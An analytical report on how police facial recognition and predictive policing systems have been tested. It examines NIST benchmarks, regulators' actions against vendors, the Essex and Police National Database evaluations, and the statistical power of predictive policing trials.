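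The panel that tested Clearview said it had followed the method the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used in 2018 to test Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software. The ACLU had compared the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the members. Because members of Congress were unlikely to be among the arrest photographs, that test measured false positives. Clearview's database, gathered from the public internet, already contained the legislators, as the ACLU pointed out in Engadget's *ACLU rejects Clearview AI's facial recognition accuracy claims* (2020). The panel had therefore measured how well the software finds people who are in its database, and politicians are unusually easy to find because so many photographs of them are online. It never searched for anyone missing from the database, so it could not measure the false positive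 identification rate (FPIR), on which an innocent person's risk depends.

The sample was also too small to support the claim about groups. With no errors in 834 searches, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and for a group with only 50 legislators it could be nearly 6% (both at 95% confidence). The 99.6% confidence level that the panel mentioned is a setting fixed by Clearview, not a measured accuracy. NIST says similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities", and their scale varies between makers.

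Clearview entered NIST's tests in 2021, first for one-to-one matching, and ranked among the top vendors in several categories, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*. Police use the product for a different task, searching for an unknown face among billions, according to a summary of Hill's New York Times article *Clearview AI finally takes part in a federal accuracy test*. FindBiometrics reported that Clearview soon afterwards also reached the top ten in every one-to-many category.

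So the software turned out to be good, although the panel had tested it poorly. But NIST's results do not establish how well Clearview's service performs, because NIST's largest mugshot database has 12 million people, while the panel searched 2.8 billion images, over 200 times as many. According to an unofficial copy of its website, Clearview AI bases claims about the accuracy of its search results partly on the one-to-one test, but the formula shows that this test cannot support them.

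### A maker and a buyer without evidence

IntelliVision, a Californian company whose software is used in home security systems, advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. Biometric Update reported in *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* that NIST's results also undermined the company's claims.

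IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported that the order became final in January 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them, but the company could do that testing itself.

Buyers can fail to test too. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC alleged that the chain had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers, such as testing the system's accuracy before using it. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid may not use the technology for surveillance for five years. Even if the software had ranked well in NIST's tests, Rite Aid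 would still have needed to test the system, because the errors also depended on its own cameras, watchlist and staff.

### What a high ranking leaves out

NIST's benchmark lets buyers compare products using results that no maker controls. It has found large differences that advertising would not reveal, even between one company's products. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), one algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 20 times as many people as another NEC algorithm. But NIST does not certify products, and makers choose which of its many results to advertise.

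IDEMIA Public Security's announcement reports that errors on visa and border photographs fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry, but it gives no error rates. That could mean a fall from 10% to 5.8% or from 0.1% to 0.058%. ROC (2025), an American maker, called itself the second-best "Western Provider" for one-to-many identification, which leaves out the leading Asian developers. A later ROC algorithm ranked from fourth to 14th in NIST's one-to-one tests, depending on the photographs.

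Rank is a poor guide to accuracy. Clearview ranked 66th for frontal mugshots in investigation mode, with only four more misses per 10,000 searches than the leader. It ranked higher for profile views in identification mode, at 40th, but had 827 more misses per 10,000 searches than the leader in that test.

Most of NIST's photographs are also better than the images police often have. Grother says face search works within a "capture envelope" of acceptable pose, lighting and sharpness. The software misses more people outside that envelope, and very small or sharply angled images can also increase false matches. A threshold that is safe for visa photographs may therefore be too low for a blurred still from a security camera. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls thresholds fixed before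 deployment "brittle", because scores shift with image quality and the size and make-up of the database.

The published comparisons give less attention to young people. NIST's one-to-many tables of differences between groups cover only adults and do not separate them by age. NIST's separate tests of how ageing affects searches show poor results for teenagers. When the database photograph showed a child in the early teens and the search photograph was ten years newer, a Clearview algorithm from early 2024 missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. Some other makers' algorithms did much better, so a police force that keeps old custody photographs of children would need to check the result for its own supplier's algorithm.

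NIST's one-to-many benchmark also leaves out human review of the results. In its 2018 report, NIST excluded live systems with human operators, the accuracy of human examiners, and faces in video, although it has since added a separate video test. People are poor at comparing photographs of strangers, and Grother reports that good algorithms now far outperform them, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. Reviewing search results is harder still, because the software has picked the few faces, out of perhaps millions, that look most like the suspect. An innocent person among them may resemble the suspect closely enough to convince an officer.

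## What did independent tests of British police facial recognition find once it was in use?

NIST's tests leave out a police force's own cameras, watchlists and officers. Outside testers have examined two British systems more closely, but both sets of results came after police had started using the systems. Essex Police had scanned crowds with live facial recognition for about a year before two studies produced very different estimates of how many wanted people it finds. Forces across the UK search the Police National Database with software that, at one tested setting, falsely matched Black and Asian people at least a hundred times as often as White people.

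### Essex Police relied on its supplier

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect different groups, so the force wrote an equality impact assessment. Big Brother Watch obtained a copy, and Computer Weekly reported that much of its evidence did not apply to the system Essex had bought. The force cited laboratory tests of software from NEC, which supplies the police in London and South Wales. It also repeated Corsight's claim that its algorithm was the least biased NIST had tested, along with a figure that NIST's published data did not support.

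Essex Police, the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council commissioned two studies. The University of Cambridge's arrived first, and NPL's followed three months later. Essex Police stopped using the cameras after reading the Cambridge results. By then it had deployed them 77 times, most recently on 26 August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited the force that November. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) attributes the pause to possible risks of inaccuracy and bias.

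### One product, two detection rates

The Cambridge researchers reportedly sent 188 actors past live cameras and found a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 50.7%, so the system missed about half of the people it should have recognised. NPL replayed its 2022 street video through the same company's software and found a TPIR of 89% at a threshold of 55.

With 188 people, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about seven percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain a gap of 38 points. The threshold doesn't fully explain the gap either, at least on NPL's video, where raising it from 45 to 63 lowered the TPIR by only about 11 points.

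The pictures are a more likely cause. The National Physical Laboratory used footage from five police deployments in London, all on sunny days, with two cameras covering the area people walked through. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge to log every walk. They asked volunteers to walk normally through the cameras' view, not to look down at their phones, and to avoid bunching in a large group. Some volunteers wore sunhats or sunglasses, as other passers-by did. These arrangements are sensible for comparing software, but in ordinary police use the light may be poorer, and a wanted person may be looking at a phone or walking in a crowd.

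Even in those favourable conditions, results varied by location and date. The software found 93% of the volunteers in the video from Piccadilly Circus on 28 July 2022 and 84% in the video from Oxford Street three weeks earlier. That gap was statistically significant and slightly larger than any gap between demographic groups. Essex Police says the Cambridge study also found that surroundings affected performance. A live test adds other sources of error, such as badly placed cameras or a computer that cannot keep up with the video. In the American field trial of 2022, cameras and their capture systems caused nearly all the errors.

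Replaying video from the live test in a laboratory would help to settle the question. If the software still missed half of the actors, the problem would lie in the pictures or in the software's ability to handle them. If it found most of the actors, the problem would lie in the live equipment or its settings. Until someone does this, the lower figure is more relevant to a force planning to put cameras on a street, and NPL's figure is the better guide to how Corsight compares with other products on the same footage.

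Essex Police says in its summary that both studies showed the algorithm "performs at a high level", but it does not give either study's TPIR. That description is hard to reconcile with a system that misses half the people it should identify. It fits the false alert rate better, since both studies found that false alerts were rare.

### Who is found and who is wrongly flagged

Both studies found that Corsight's software recognised Black men more reliably than any other group. Cambridge found the difference statistically significant and NPL did not, but the two results are compatible. NPL's TPIR at threshold 55 was 94% for Black men and 86% for White men, the highest and lowest of its groups, but it had only 51 Black men and 86 White men to compare. A gap is also harder to see when a system finds nearly everyone, because no group can score above 100%, whereas groups have much more room to differ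 at a TPIR near 50%.

This disparity concerns correct matches, so it does not mean that the cameras mistake innocent Black men for suspects. If 100 Black men and 100 White men on the watchlist walked past, the system would miss six of the Black men and 14 of the White men at NPL's rates. One could argue that this wrongs nobody, because police were entitled to look for all 200, and that the remedy is to find more of the White men. The objection is that the law is then enforced more heavily against one group for the same conduct. The effect would be greater if Black men were also over-represented on the watchlist, but nobody can work out its size because Essex Police does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists.

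Unequal false matches are a different problem, because they can lead police to stop people who are not on any watchlist. NPL's results on this depended heavily on the threshold. At 55, with 180,000 faces on the watchlist, only three volunteers triggered false alerts: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. At 50 and below, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) differed significantly between groups. With a more realistic watchlist of 18,000 faces, the rate for the worst-affected group at threshold 50 exceeded the 1 in 1,000 limit that national police guidance suggests for most deployments. NPL therefore rated the software equitable at 55 but not at 50.

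Essex Police writes that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is true at the threshold the force chose, but not at every threshold NPL tested. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser also weighed a lower setting of 51, only one point above a setting that NPL considered unfair.

Finding no significant gap at 55 is also weak evidence that no gap exists. All three volunteers with false alerts were Asian or Black. If the software had picked three of the 401 volunteers at random, there would have been about a one in five chance that none of them was White, so the result is equally consistent with a fair system and with a biased one that makes few mistakes. Under NPL's criteria, a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a biased system can pass if the test is too small to detect the bias.

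### How Essex returned to using the cameras

Essex Police resumed using live facial recognition in 2026, at a threshold of 55. It had consulted the scientific adviser and a local data ethics committee, which told it not to favour one study over the other. It had also analysed its own past deployments and found no sign of disparity between groups after an alert, a police intervention or an arrest.

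As in the London trials, missed suspects left no record, so that analysis could not show whether the cameras missed more White suspects than Black ones, the disparity both studies had reported. The force's data could show a difference in false alerts, but there were so few that detecting one would take a long time.

Corsight also worked on the software during the pause, and told the force that it had reduced the disparity and was working on further improvements. This may well be true, but Essex Police describes no independent test of the changes. NPL tested a version called Apollo 4. If the force now uses a later one, the 89% figure and the finding of fairness at threshold 55 may no longer apply. NPL could repeat its test fairly easily because it already has the video, and Essex would learn more by repeating the live test too.

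### The Police National Database

The second system is much more widely used. Trained operators use it for retrospective searches of custody photographs in the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. The German company Cognitec supplies the search software. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report commissioned by the Home Office, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software on photographs of the same 401 volunteers who had walked past the London cameras.

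The volunteers supplied 3,914 photographs: custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures like those an officer might take in the street, digital camera shots and selfies. NPL put one custody-style photograph of each volunteer into a database with about 180,000 real custody images, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It then used the other photographs to run 3,513 searches for people who were in the database (mated searches), and all of the photographs to run 3,914 searches for people who were not (non-mated searches).

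With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. It ranked the right person second in two others and could not process the photograph in the remaining one. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives, but the true positive identification rate (TPIR) fell to 91.9%. This rate was 98% for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people.

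At 0.8, false positives appeared and were far more uneven. The last column below shows roughly how many false matches produced each rate, assuming every volunteer supplied the same number of photographs.

| Group | Volunteers | FPIR at 0.8 | False matches (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 1 |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 38 |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 60 |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 2 |
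| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 58 |
| All men | 198 | 1.5% | 29 |
| All women | 203 | 3.8% | 75 |

The FPIR for Black people was 5.5%, almost 140 times the rate for White people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the rate for White people is based on about one false match, and one more would have halved the ratio, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Nearly all of the false matches for Black people involved women, which the overall rate does not show. The FPIR was also much higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

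A false match in this kind of search harms the person whose custody picture the software has wrongly returned as a possible suspect's, rather than the person in the original photograph, who remains unidentified. Because false matches tend to pair people from the same demographic group, the extra errors on photographs of Black women mostly put other Black women at risk.

The test was probably easier than real police work in two ways. NPL's photographs were sharp, with the eyes open and about 200 pixels apart, whereas a still from a security camera may be blurred or taken from above. The police database is also larger than NPL's, with millions of custody images. If the comparisons were independent, a database ten times the size of NPL's would raise the FPIR at 0.8 from 5.5% to about 43% for Black people, and from 0.04% to 0.4% for White people. The true increase would be smaller because errors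 cluster on particular faces.

The test also shows why Essex could not rely on results for another company's product: a finding of bias, or of no bias, applies only to the algorithm and setting tested. With the same volunteers, Corsight's software was best at recognising Black men, while Cognitec's was worse at recognising Black people than White or Asian people.

### From the first warning to publication

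The database's face search had its last major upgrade in 2021. NPL collected its test photographs in 2022. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, which reproduces the government's answers to MPs. NPL delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October, and the Home Office published it in December.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, found out only days before the public did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. At about 25,000 searches a month, forces would have made some 350,000 between the warning to ministers and publication.

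In response to the draft findings, police leaders raised the face-match threshold to reduce the bias, but they reversed the change a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a British team of investigative journalists, obtained documents in which police chiefs recorded that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

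The higher threshold thus removed three-quarters of all results. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of them were correct, because removing wrong matches spares officers wasted work and innocent people suspicion, while removing correct ones lets offenders go unidentified. In NPL's test, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 91.9% of correct matches, which suggests that a strict threshold loses few of them, but that test used good photographs. Poor photographs lower the scores of correct matches too, and NPL warned that the threshold might need adjusting for image quality. The police could have checked a sample of the lost matches to see how many had led to the right person. The complaint about fewer leads does not show how many were correct, because an investigator who receives a list of faces cannot tell at first which leads are worthless.

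The share of searches that returned a possible match later rose further. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites police inspectors' figures of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. This figure may not cover exactly the same kinds of search as the earlier ones. A search also counts towards the 74% whether or not any of the faces returned belonged to the right person.

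### Do trained people catch the errors?

The Home Office replied that the software does not decide who becomes a suspect. A trained operator looks at the faces it returns, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms and looks for other evidence. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the government says police are confident that these practices "protect the public from the identified bias".

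NPL's test provides no evidence on this, because it excluded human review. Review probably does reduce harm, since an operator can dismiss a face that is plainly the wrong person, and an alibi can clear someone whose face looks right. But review can reduce errors without removing the bias. If operators rejected nine out of ten false matches for every group, then at NPL's rates for a threshold of 0.8, 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database would leave about 5.5 false matches for Black people and 0.04 for White people. The ratio between the groups would be the same as without review. To close the gap, operators would have to reject a larger share of the false matches for the groups that have more of them.

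The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) to examine how police forces used these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence that they had to follow up before acting on it, and some made too few further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

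These findings contradict the claim that established practice reliably protects people, since the second check depends on investigators knowing they have to make it. They do not show that the safeguard usually fails, because "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" could describe a rare lapse among nearly 300,000 searches a year. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Pete Fussey, who observed the London trials and later advised the police, was more critical. He pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, and that the inspectors had given examples of investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value.

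The inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposed some people to false matches when they should not have been in the database. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, almost a year after the Home Office had published NPL's results.

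Poor record-keeping makes the harm difficult to measure. CaraComp reports that forces did not always log their use of the searches. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that people could therefore become suspects without learning why. Without a log, an inspector cannot trace a wrongful arrest to a false match, and a low count of known cases may only reflect missing records. Researchers could test the Home Office's claim directly by planting searches with known answers in operators' ordinary work, using suitable photographs the laboratory already has, and counting how many false matches operators approve for each group.

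### What the data protection audits covered

In August 2026 the ICO published mixed results from its audits of five police forces in England and Wales. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was better for live than for retrospective facial recognition. One possible reason is that live deployments happen in public and have attracted years of protest and litigation, while retrospective searches take place in police offices.

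An audit of this kind checks whether a force handles personal data lawfully and has someone in charge of the risks, but not how often the software is wrong. Biometric Update reports that the ICO gave Essex Police a "reasonable" level of assurance for its live facial recognition while the force had the cameras switched off because of doubts about their accuracy. Both judgements could be correct, because a force can have sound procedures for managing a system that performs badly. The public may expect a regulator's approval to cover accuracy too. In the ICO's research, 53% of people named accuracy among the most important factors in regulating police facial recognition, ahead of officer training (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%).

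The ICO, HMICFRS and NPL each examined a different part of the process, and none of them followed a search from the original picture through to an arrest. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a new law and an independent watchdog for police use of such technologies. The watchdog could be given the task of following searches from picture to arrest.

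## How do developers' trials of predictive policing compare with independent ones?

The founders of PredPol, once the best-known maker of crime forecasting software, reported with colleagues that patrols using their forecasts cut crime in Los Angeles by 7.4%. Researchers with no stake in a software company evaluated trials in two other American cities and found no statistically significant reduction. Those trials cannot refute the founders' claim, because they used different software and were too small to detect a 7.4% fall. But the founders' evidence is also weaker than the figure suggests, because their trial showed that the software forecast crime better than police analysts did but didn't show that it prevented more crime.

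### The founders' trial in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, borrowed their model from the study of earthquakes. A crime, like an earthquake, can set off others nearby, for instance when a burglar returns to the same street a few days later. The software divided each police area into boxes 150 metres square and calculated an expected rate of crime for box *n* at time *t*:

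λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's background rate, which the software estimated from the past 365 days. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would add 0.02 expected crimes a day at first, half that after a week and almost nothing after two months. The software ranked the boxes once a day and put the top 20 on a map for officers.

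Mohler and colleagues compared the forecasts' accuracy with that of crime analysts, who chose the same number of boxes by their usual methods. Patrols could have skewed the comparison by preventing the predicted crimes. To avoid this, the researchers gave officers in two districts of Kent, England, neither set of boxes. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, they scored each method only on days when officers were using the other method's map. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes.

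| Area | Random boxes | Map of the past week's crimes | Analyst | PredPol founders' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The model predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as large a share of crime as the analysts did. Its advantage was largest in Los Angeles, partly because the analyst there did no better than a simple count of the past week's crimes. The model predicted about 1.6 times as large a share as that count did.

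Comparing the model with a map of the past year's crimes would have been a harder test. Mohler and colleagues did not report that comparison for these areas, although they cited earlier work in which similar models beat long-term maps. Such a map might have predicted crime nearly as well as the model did. In Southwest, 62% of the model's boxes were still in the same places 30 days later, which suggests that it was mostly finding blocks with persistently high crime. A yearly count would find many of those blocks too.

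To test whether the forecasts helped prevent crime, the researchers ran a field trial in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the analyst and the model both produced a map, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They visited the boxes when they had spare time. The design was strong because the same officers worked in the same neighbourhoods under both conditions.

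The natural way to analyse such a trial is to compare the number of crimes on the two kinds of day. Mohler and colleagues did not report that comparison, but it follows from the totals they published:

| Division | Days with model's map | Crimes per day | Days with analyst's map | Crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 5.58 | 62 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 8.73 | 82 | 8.93 |
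| Southwest | 117 | 8.38 | 117 | 8.43 |

Overall there was about 1% less crime on the model's days, a difference well within the range of chance.

The 7.4% comes from a different calculation. For each kind of map, Mohler and colleagues estimated how the day's crime varied with the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes. An extra 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes on the model's days and 0.47 fewer on the analysts' days, but only the first result was statistically significant. At average patrol levels, that result amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4% of the 58 they would have expected with no patrols in the boxes.

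The random number determined which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes. On high-crime days, officers answer more calls and have less time to patrol. Days with long patrols could therefore have less crime even if the patrols prevented none. Mohler and colleagues themselves inferred from the length of visits that incoming calls determined how much free time officers had.

This problem should affect both kinds of day, so it does not easily explain why the model's patrols seemed to work better. Chance can easily explain it, since the gap between the two estimates is 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes and its standard error, calculated from the published ones, is about 0.67. A gap smaller than its standard error is weak evidence of any difference.

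The software may still have reduced crime. If patrols cut crime by 7.4% with the model's map and by about half as much with the analysts' map, crime would differ by only about 4% between the two kinds of day, which is too little for a 510-day trial to detect reliably.

Mohler and another author, Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, and three more of the seven authors sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The authors disclosed the company ties, but none of them was independent of both the maker and its potential customers. They projected that the software would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year compared with no patrols in the boxes. By the same method, the analysts' maps would save $8.2 million, so the software would save about $9 million more than the maps, if the difference between them is real.

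### Shreveport and Philadelphia

RAND, a non-profit American research institute, evaluated a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. The police department's own staff had built the forecasting model, so no company had a product to sell. The model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot-wide cell over the next month, and police maps highlighted cells where the chance was 40% or more. Three districts, chosen at random from six, used overtime money to send officers to those cells. The other three used theirs to send officers to places where property crimes had recently clustered.

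Over seven months, districts that used the forecasts averaged about 40 fewer property crimes than the year before, while districts without them averaged 24 fewer. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect.

RAND also calculated the trial's statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Shreveport's tests had a power of 0.1 to 0.3, and the trial was likely to detect a fall in crime in the forecast districts only if the fall was about 30% or more. The trial had little chance of detecting a benefit as small as the one PredPol's founders reported.

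The police also did not carry out the programme as planned. Commanders never held the monthly meetings at which they were supposed to agree on tactics. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to about 400 in the last four. In the two forecast districts that put in the most effort, crime fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts during the first four months. The programme might have worked while officers carried it out, but RAND warned against this conclusion because it had run many comparisons and crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by similar amounts in earlier years.

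It was also unclear how much the forecasts added. The highlighted cells changed little from month to month, and when a new map arrived, RAND's researchers heard officers say they already knew where the hot spots were.

Three years later, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested police responses to forecasts from HunchLab, a product of the software company Azavea. None of them had a financial interest in HunchLab, so the team was independent of its maker. But several of them, including the deputy commissioner in charge of patrols, worked for its buyer, the Philadelphia police.

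Researchers divided 20 police districts at random into four groups of five. In one group, officers heard at roll call which three boxes, each 500 feet across, the software had picked for the shift. A second group also had a marked police car to patrol the boxes, and a third had an unmarked car instead. The fourth group had no access to the software. The trial ran for three months on property crime and three on violent crime.

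With marked cars, property crime in and immediately around the boxes was 31% lower than in the control districts, but the 95% interval ran from 73% lower to 78% higher. It was 11% higher with roll-call briefings and 13% higher with unmarked cars. None of these three differences was significant. In the violent crime phase, the districts with marked cars had 24% more crime than the controls, but the numbers were very small.

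These wide intervals reflect how rarely anything happened in such small places during one shift. Over the whole property crime phase, the five control districts recorded only 68 property crimes in the areas under study. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, calculated that the trial had only a 14% chance of detecting even a 60% fall in the share of days with a property crime in the boxes. They then worked out how other designs would have done:

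| Change to the Philadelphia design | Chance of detecting a 60% fall |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Six months instead of three | 14% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of five | 24% |
| 4.6 times as many districts, as in a city like London | 32% |
| Boxes with 10 times the area | 63% |
| Boxes with 15 times the area | 85% |

Of these single changes, only the largest boxes gave adequate statistical power. Taylor and Ratcliffe point out that larger boxes would also bring more residents under police scrutiny. A trial with adequate power could therefore cause more of the harm that critics fear.

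Even a clear result in Philadelphia would have left the value of the software uncertain, because the control districts had neither forecasts nor a dedicated car. A marked car visiting three places chosen by officers might have done just as well. Ratcliffe and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted to compare patrol tactics. They had also put the software at a disadvantage by requiring three boxes in every district, even quiet ones, and by allowing some random variation in the boxes to keep officers from getting bored.

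PredPol's founders reported better results than the two independent trials largely because they analysed their data differently. RAND and the Philadelphia team compared places that had the programme with places that did not, while PredPol's founders reported how crime varied with patrol time. Comparing the two kinds of day in Los Angeles directly shows no significant effect either.

### Fewer than 100 hits in Plainfield

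Journalists later examined PredPol's forecasts without the company's help. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation that investigates technology, obtained predictions for 38 police departments from an unsecured server. In 2023, by which time PredPol had renamed itself Geolitica, The Markup measured the accuracy of the predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey.

The journalists needed to know where officers had patrolled because a visit might have prevented the predicted crime. PredPol's founders had tested accuracy on maps that officers were not using for the same reason. Only Plainfield supplied enough patrol records for the analysis. According to those records, officers visited just 129 of 23,760 predicted locations. Police officials said that even those visits were coincidences, because the department had never used the software to direct patrols. The Plainfield data therefore allowed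 an almost ideal test of the forecasts, with little interference from patrols.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reports that fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 predictions, or less than half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type, place and shift. The hit rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

No forecaster could have scored much higher under the same rules, because Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the ten months, while the software made about 80 predictions a day. Even if every crime had matched exactly one prediction, the hit rate would have been only 1.4%. The low rate partly reflects how many boxes the software named. A police department could reasonably complain about that, but it is a different problem from choosing the wrong boxes.

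A fairer test is to ask what share of crimes the boxes caught and how many the same number of random boxes would have caught. The Markup wrote that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", but gave no figure for the darts. A rough one is possible for robbery and assault:

- Plainfield covers about six square miles, so one of the 600-foot boxes that the journalists used takes up about 0.2% of the city.
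- The software made about 19 robbery and assault predictions a day, each lasting a little under half a day, so about nine were active at any time.
- Nine boxes cover at most 2% of the city, so random boxes would have caught about 2% of these crimes.

The software correctly forecast 20 of 139 robberies and assaults, or 14%, roughly seven times as many as random boxes would have. For burglary, it forecast eight of 116, or 7%, against about 3% for random boxes. The software was therefore clearly better than chance at forecasting robbery and assault, and perhaps slightly better at forecasting burglary, where eight hits are too few to be sure.

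Beating random boxes is a low standard, because any officer knows that some streets have more crime than others. In Maidstone, a map of one week's crimes predicted about 60 times as many crimes as random boxes did. The Markup did not test a map of Plainfield's past crimes, so nobody knows whether the department learned anything for its first-year fee of $20,500 that it could not have learned from its own records.

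The journalists sent Geolitica their findings and method, but the company, which was about to close, did not respond. SoundThinking, which had hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought the prediction code. Geolitica had offered a partial defence earlier, when it warned police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well in places with little crime. Elgin has about twice Plainfield's population.

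Geolitica's website also featured praise from a Plainfield sergeant, who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. A captain in the same department told The Markup that he did not know of the incident, and said of the software, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all."

### Routine use in Los Angeles

Los Angeles, where PredPol's founders had run their trial, went on to use the software across the city. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General tried to find out whether it was working and published the results in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

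The inspector general found that patrol time in PredPol boxes rose by 41% between 2017 and 2018, while vehicle crime, the only kind the department used the software to forecast, fell by 3%. But the department's two systems for recording patrol time gave very different totals. For the Devonshire area, one showed 3,877 hours in a year and the other 901. For Harbor, the first showed nine hours and the second 373. The inspector general abandoned the more detailed analysis and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the figures.

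Officers sometimes forgot to log their arrival and departure, which was one source of error. The founders' trial had relied on a similar log for the patrol minutes used to calculate the 7.4%. Random mistakes like these would usually hide an effect rather than create one, but they are another reason to be cautious about the estimate.

In vehicle tracking data from January 2019, 74% of 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted under 30 seconds. Most were probably officers driving through. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. In the founders' trial, the average recorded visit had lasted 20 minutes. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because tracking picks up brief passes that a log kept by officers would miss, but the difference is large enough to suggest that routine use was much less intensive than use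 in the trial. Even if the trial's result was right, it may not have applied to the way the police later used the software.

Police leaders announced changes to the programme seven months after the review, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. By then Los Angeles had been using PredPol for about eight years, and neither the police nor their inspector could say whether it reduced crime.

### When patrols create the data

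Forecasting software is trained on police records, which depend partly on where officers patrol. A forecast that sends officers to one district may therefore lead them to record more crime there, which raises the district's next forecast.

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but the records happen to start with 60 crimes in A and 50 in B. Each day the software sends the only spare patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds one crime that nobody would have reported. The table shows the records after 100 days, first if they include only crimes that patrols find, and then if residents of each district also report four crimes a day.

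| | Recorded crimes in A | Recorded crimes in B | A's excess over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 | 20% |
| After 100 days, patrol finds only | 160 | 50 | 220% |
| After 100 days, with residents' reports | 560 | 450 | 24% |

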